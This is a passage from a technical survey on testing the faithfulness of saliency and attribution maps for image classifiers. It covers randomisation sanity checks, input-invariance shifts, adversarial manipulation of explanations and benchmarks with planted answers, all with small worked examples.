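| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 | 11.6 | **11.5** |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** | 12.2 | 10.75 |

Each of the three maps is the best on at least one criterion. The top map lists the exact effect of removing each feature individually, so its infidelity over single removals is zero. But keeping just its two highest-scoring features gives an output of only 1, while keeping just the middle map's two highest-scoring features gives 7. Removing the bottom map's two highest-scoring features leaves an output of just 1.

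According to Shanklin and colleagues, the criteria disagree because an attribution map has no single definite interpretation. It can be read as a prediction of how the output changes when each feature is altered, a ranking of the features by importance, or a selection of a few that matter. Each criterion tests one of these readings. They therefore don't think that more accurate measurement would make the criteria agree, or that one criterion must capture the true meaning of faithfulness.

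This account fits the evidence better than the idea that all the tests are noisy versions of one ideal test. The artefacts are still a problem, because the network's reaction to blank squares and a reward for blurring both distort the result, whatever the map is meant to show.

A case study of US credit denials shows how much a setting can narrow the choice of attribution method. Lenders must send applicants a notice listing the reasons for a denial, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose those reasons. Suppose that a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but have no effect separately. Past late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting only the credit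 history or only the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either entry listed in the notice.

Ranking by single removals would fix this case but fail when a penalty applies if at least one of two problems is present. Removing either problem alone then changes nothing, so neither is counted as a cause. Shanklin and colleagues find that the rules support comparing the applicant with someone close to the approval threshold, since the official guidance gives such a comparison as an example. They find no rule on how to treat interactions, so a lender who uses Shapley values for these notices would have to justify that choice separately.

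## Experiments that change the model or plant the answer

Researchers can also test a map by altering the network instead of the image, which avoids the strange images that removal tests create. If a map describes what a network has learned, destroying the learned weights should change the map.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues ran this experiment on Inception v3. They replaced the top layer's weights with random numbers and recomputed the map, then did the same one block further down, and so on for 17 steps, until no learned weights remained. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged. They repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing.

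They compared each new map with the original by the rank correlation of the pixel scores, once with signs and once with absolute values. They also used two measures of visual similarity, including the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch. Over 50 images, the average similarity between a gradient map and pure noise was within 0.002 of zero on all these measures, so a clearly positive value means that the new map retains some of the original.

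In a separate experiment, the team shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing about how images relate to labels, so it can only guess on new images. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
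| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into pieces |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit stays highlighted |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, outline stays | Signs change, outline stays |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass, while guided backpropagation fails, as does Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM. In one of their examples, a network estimates children's age from skeletal X-rays. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with entirely random weights, so a doctor who relied on the map would have learned nothing about how the trained network reached its estimate.

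The results in the last row come from multiplying by the image. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied the input by random vectors instead of the gradient, the product still looked like the input. On MNIST the background is black, so it scores zero whatever the network has learned. They also explained why outlines appear in a random network with one convolutional layer of 3 by 3 filters. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby units are on. In a uniform region the same units are on everywhere, so the gradient is constant, but it changes at an edge because different units are on there.

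Other experiments also found that the result depends on the method. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that DeepLIFT and all methods that leave the gradient unmodified respond to random weights, but that this depends on how one draws the weights. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), LRP maps of a bird kept the bird's shape after several blocks of weights were randomized. Maps from the paper's modified version of LRP lost much of the shape.

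### Whether the test is fair

Integrated gradients pass the randomization test if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions but fail if it uses absolute values, as Sundararajan and Taly pointed out in 2018. Adebayo and colleagues' measurements agree, since the signed correlations fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The signed comparison is the right one for a method whose signs have a meaning, though comparing absolute values is still informative about what a viewer will notice.

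Yona and Greenfeld object that the outcome depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network should use the digit, and a random network may also respond mainly to it. The two networks' maps could then be similar and both correct. ImageNet photographs have a milder form of the problem, since most show one centred object.

They express the objection in the language of causal inference. The task influences both the trained network and the images on which one computes maps, so it confounds the comparison. Their corrected effect of training on the map averages over tasks:

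Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(task t | image x),

where S is the map, Mₜ is the network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. To make the two maps differ, they trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of an MNIST digit was missing. On intact digits, its guided backpropagation map clearly differed from that of a random network.

This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights. It doesn't show that the maps are informative on ordinary tasks, and the X-ray example remains a practical failure. Yona and Greenfeld also accept that one shouldn't use a method that ignores the model, but they worry that a careful version of the test may be so easy to pass that it can't distinguish between the existing methods.

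Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between removal tests and randomisation tests. When they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Under randomisation, however, guided backpropagation does worse than all three.

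They blame the randomisation test, partly because SSIM rewards noise. For two patches A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances, and C is a small constant. With both variances at 1 and C at 0.01, a covariance of 0.5 gives 0.50 and a covariance of 0 gives 0.005. Binder and colleagues prove that zero covariance gives the lowest expected value if negative covariances are excluded. A method that returned fresh random numbers each time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may be just that.

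Another problem is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, nothing above them can, so a correct map must give that pixel zero both before and after randomisation. Strongly active units also tend to remain influential. For example, suppose two groups contain the same number of units, and every activation in the first is at least ten times any activation in the second. If random weights give the first group a positive total, the second group's total has at most about a 3% chance of exceeding it.

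The two-pixel network behaves the same way. At (3, 1) its hidden units are 5, 1 and 0. With new output weights a, b and c, gradient times input is (6a, b − a). If the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, x₁ has the larger absolute score in 89% of draws, as it did with the original weights, but the larger signed score in only half. The ranking by absolute score usually stays the same because x₁ drives the most active unit, whereas the signs depend on the weights that were replaced.

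Skip connections preserve even more of a network's output after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised a late layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores before and after still correlated strongly. In the LRP map, the part that came through the skip connection hardly changed, while the weaker part that came through the random weights changed a lot. A method whose map changed completely would have misrepresented this network.

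These are strong arguments against ranking methods by how much their maps change. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation changes a map at all. Several of them helped to invent LRP, which does badly under the original test, but the proofs don't depend on that. Their removal test is weaker evidence, since such tests can favour smooth maps. The argument about intact lower layers doesn't apply to guided backpropagation in the X-ray example, where every weight was random.

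### Revised randomisation tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in two ways. One was a smooth version, which averages each method's maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them, to reduce the effect of noise in the maps. Gradient-based methods then looked much less sensitive to the weights, while guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP scored about the same as before. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise explains only part of the original ranking.

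The efficient version drops the comparison between maps. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the map has become:

score = (ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained).

Here ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the pixel scores, which is low if most scores fall into a few bins and high if they spread evenly. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on four combinations of network and data, and no method was best on all four. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient, the reverse of the 2018 result.

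That reversal is hard to interpret, because a histogram ignores where the scores are. If randomisation turned the map (6, −2) into (−2, 6), every pixel would have a new score, but the entropy would be the same and the method would get zero. The efficient version measures whether a random network's map looks more random, not whether the map depends on the weights. A control with purely random maps usually scored low, as it should, but the epsilon rule, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad (a gradient averaged over noisy copies of the image) scored even lower in some settings.

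Hedström and colleagues also evaluated the tests themselves. They checked, for instance, whether a ranking of methods stays the same after a minor disturbance and changes after a severe one, and combined the results into a reliability score between 0 and 1. In each of 16 settings, one of the revised tests scored higher than the original, by between 0.001 and 0.14, but no test scored above 0.74. Hedström and colleagues therefore advise against judging a method by any single test. All ten methods responded to randomisation to some degree, so they all pass by the yes-or-no standard.

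Developers still use the original version. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, a vision transformer designed to show how much each patch contributes. Correlations between the original maps and those of randomised models were low, which the paper takes as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". Low correlations rule out maps that ignore the weights, but noise would also have produced them, so the result doesn't support that strong a conclusion.

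### The same function in another encoding

A test can also change the network and the input together without changing the prediction. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then built a second network with the same weights for the same digits shifted to values from −1 to 0. To cancel a shift of m, each first-layer unit with weights w and bias b gets the new bias b − w · m. Both networks produce the same output and gradient for every digit. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the attribution maps should also be the same, and call this requirement input invariance.

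The two-pixel network can be shifted in the same way. Subtracting 1 from both pixels turns the image (3, 1) into (2, 0), and adding 1 to the bias of each hidden unit restores the output of 4.

| Map | Original encoding | Shifted encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |
| Gradient times input | (6, −2) | (4, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (6, −2) | (2, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (6, −2) | (6, −2) |

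In the shifted encoding, x₂ is stored as 0, so gradient times input assigns it 0, although raising it still lowers the output. Both gradient-times-input maps sum to 4, so checking the sum would not reveal the change. Integrated gradients with baseline (0, 0) now sum to 2, which is also correct because (0, 0) in the new encoding stands for a grey image whose output is 2.

Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST. The gradient, guided backpropagation and PatternNet gave identical maps for both networks, while gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gave different ones. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gave identical maps when the shift was constant, but not when it was a checkerboard pattern. By designing the shift, they also made a drawing of a cat appear in the map of a digit. PatternAttribution, which takes its reference from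 the data, was unaffected.

The failure of integrated gradients is less serious than it looks, because it disappears if the user shifts the baseline along with the data. The difference x − x′ and the gradients along the line then stay the same, so the map is identical for every constant shift, including the checkerboard. The map changes in the experiment because the baseline no longer represents the same picture. The problem is worse for gradient times input and the basic LRP rule, which implicitly use zero as their reference. Much image software subtracts an average colour before passing the image to the network, so zero stands for that colour instead of black.

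Kindermans and colleagues also say that the gradient and guided backpropagation would give different maps for two networks that have different weights but the same output for every input. They are right about guided backpropagation but wrong about the gradient, which depends only on the function the network computes. Guided backpropagation passes the shift test, although its maps barely change when the weights are randomized.

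### Nearly the same image, a different map

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, kept the network fixed and searched for tiny changes to an image that would alter its attribution map. They could make the map of a dog look like the map of a cat while the picture still looked like the same dog. This worked on VGG-16 for all six methods they tried, including the gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP, with 100 images per method. The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically moved by about a thousandth. Three other networks gave comparable results.

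Integrated gradients satisfy completeness for both the original and the altered image. The output is nearly the same for both, so the two maps have nearly the same sum, but they highlight different parts of the image. A criterion that fixes only the sum lets the individual scores vary almost freely. The jump of integrated gradients near (2, 1) in the two-pixel network is a small example of this.

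For the gradient, Dombrowski and colleagues explain the effect by curvature. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each input is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way. On a circle with a radius of 0.01, for example, a step of 0.01 turns it by 57 degrees. They prove a bound of this kind:

change in gradient direction ≤ (largest curvature) × (distance along the surface).

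A ReLU network has kinks, where the curvature is infinite, so the bound gives no protection. Replacing each ReLU with a smooth curve makes the bound finite, and smoother curves make it tighter. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore computed the map from a smoothed copy of the network and left the network that makes the predictions unchanged. Smoothing largely restored the original maps, and attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were much less successful. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 times as many passes.

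The manipulated gradient is still the true derivative at the altered image, but a derivative at one image cannot be assumed to apply to all images that look the same. Smoothing produces a steadier map, but of a slightly different function.

In 2020, Anders and colleagues showed that for any classifier, one can construct another that behaves the same on the data but has very different attribution maps. This is possible because real images occupy only a small part of the space of all pixel values, and the network's behaviour elsewhere can vary without affecting its output on real images.

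To see how, suppose that every image in the data has a left pixel three times as bright as the right one, as in (3, 1). Adding c · (x₁ − 3x₂) to the output of the two-pixel network then changes nothing on the data, because the added term is always zero there. But it changes the maps:

| c | Output at (3, 1) | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | (6, −2) | (3.5, 0.5) |
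| −1 | 4 | (3, 1) | (0.5, 3.5) |
| −2 | 4 | (0, 4) | (−2.5, 6.5) |

Every map in the table is complete when the baseline is black. A company could choose c so that its model appears to ignore x₁, and comparing predictions on the data would not reveal this. The maps accurately describe three functions that differ only on images that never occur. A removal test would detect the difference, because blanking x₁ gives (0, 1), which lies outside the data.

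Anders and colleagues proposed keeping only the part of the map that lies along the directions in which the data vary. In this example, that turns the gradient into (1.2, 0.4) for every c, so the manipulation has no effect. But these are also the uninformative weights f(x) · x/‖x‖² from the section on exact decompositions. The example is extreme because its data vary in only one direction. More of the map would remain with real images, but one first has to estimate the directions in which they vary.

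### Planted answers

None of these experiments shows what the correct map is. Researchers can come closer to finding it by designing the task so that they know which pixels matter.

Yona and Greenfeld added a random rectangle, a circle or nothing to each MNIST image. They trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. For another task, they placed two small photographs side by side, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The correct label was always the class of the photograph from the first group. A ResNet-18 reached 77% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

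In Yona and Greenfeld's examples, both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for one MNIST network and the digit for the other. For the pair of photographs, the trained network's maps had positive scores only on the espresso, while a random network's maps also covered the baboon. Yona and Greenfeld tested only these two methods and give pictures but no numerical measure of how well either succeeded.

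Their success is also consistent with the finding that guided backpropagation barely depends on the chosen class. Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, each trained to ignore one of the objects. Early layers can learn to suppress an object that never matters, which removes it from the map for every class. A harder test would compare one network's maps for two classes that are both in the picture.

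The grid pointing game plants the answer by combining photographs of different classes into a mosaic. It computes the map for one class and records what share of the positive scores falls in the cell containing that class. In a grid of nine, a uniform map scores one ninth. A method that produces the same pattern for every class can't do well, because the correct cell changes with the class. However, the mosaic is an unusual image, and a network may legitimately use other cells, for example when a dog in one cell lowers the score for "cat".

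Other benchmarks control the scene more closely:

- CLEVR-XAI, by Arras and colleagues, uses the questions about artificial scenes described in the section on LRP. It measures the share of relevance on the objects a question concerns, and the share of the top pixels that lie on them.
- FunnyBirds consists of computer-drawn birds whose species depends on parts such as the beak and wings. The software can redraw a bird without its beak, so a map's score for the beak can be compared with a real change in output, without a blank square.
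- Yilun Zhou and colleagues (2022) changed the labels of ordinary images and inserted a feature, such as a watermark, that predicts the new labels. If a network reaches an accuracy that is impossible without the feature, it must be using it. They tested saliency maps, attention weights and methods that select words from a text, and found shortcomings in all three.

High accuracy proves that the network uses the planted feature, but the network may also respond to features that don't help with the task. In the task with two photographs, the baboon carries no information about the label, but a network with 77% accuracy might still react to it. A map that showed this reaction would correctly describe the network but lose points in the benchmark.

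### Whether an exact sum helps to find the answer

Most scores in these benchmarks can't reward an exact sum, because rescaling a map doesn't change them. The dummy axiom (a pixel without any effect scores zero) matters more. A small network separates this property from an exact sum:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂).

The last two terms cancel, so x₁ is the planted answer and x₂ has no effect. At (1, 1) the output is 1.

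| Method | Map | Sum | Share on x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | 1 | 100% |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (1, 0) | 1 | 100% |
| Positive-only LRP | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 50% |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) | 2 | 50% |

Positive-only LRP produces attributions that sum exactly to the output, but it does no better than guided backpropagation because both drop the negative signal that would have cancelled the credit for x₂. The gradient gives the correct attribution, although its values need not sum to the output. In networks with less cancellation, positive-only LRP can do well, as it did for Arras and colleagues.

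The HiLRP experiments on vision transformers are consistent with this, because the maps for Swin-B and EfficientViT-B1 located objects equally well although EfficientViT-B1 lost far more relevance. Sarpong and Commey trace failed sanity checks and manipulated maps to assumptions that a method leaves unstated, such as its reference or its rule for dividing the total. Their explanation seems right for localisation too, since the division rule determines where the scores go.

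The HiLRP pointing scores, like many other localisation results, come from ordinary photographs with the object marked. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, tested whether a ResNet-50 has better maps if training pulls images of the same class together in its internal representation. The maps did better in tests of faithfulness and of stability under small changes, but they differed less between classes. A comparison of Grad-CAM maps with exact outlines of the objects in ImageNet photographs was inconclusive.

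Arrighi and colleagues treat agreement with human outlines as a separate property from faithfulness, because an outline records where a person sees the object. If a classifier recognises boats by the water, a correct map highlights the water and scores badly, while a map that traces the boat gets a perfect score. An outline becomes a planted answer only when the rest of the picture can't help the network identify the object, for example when the network was trained on boats pasted onto random backgrounds.
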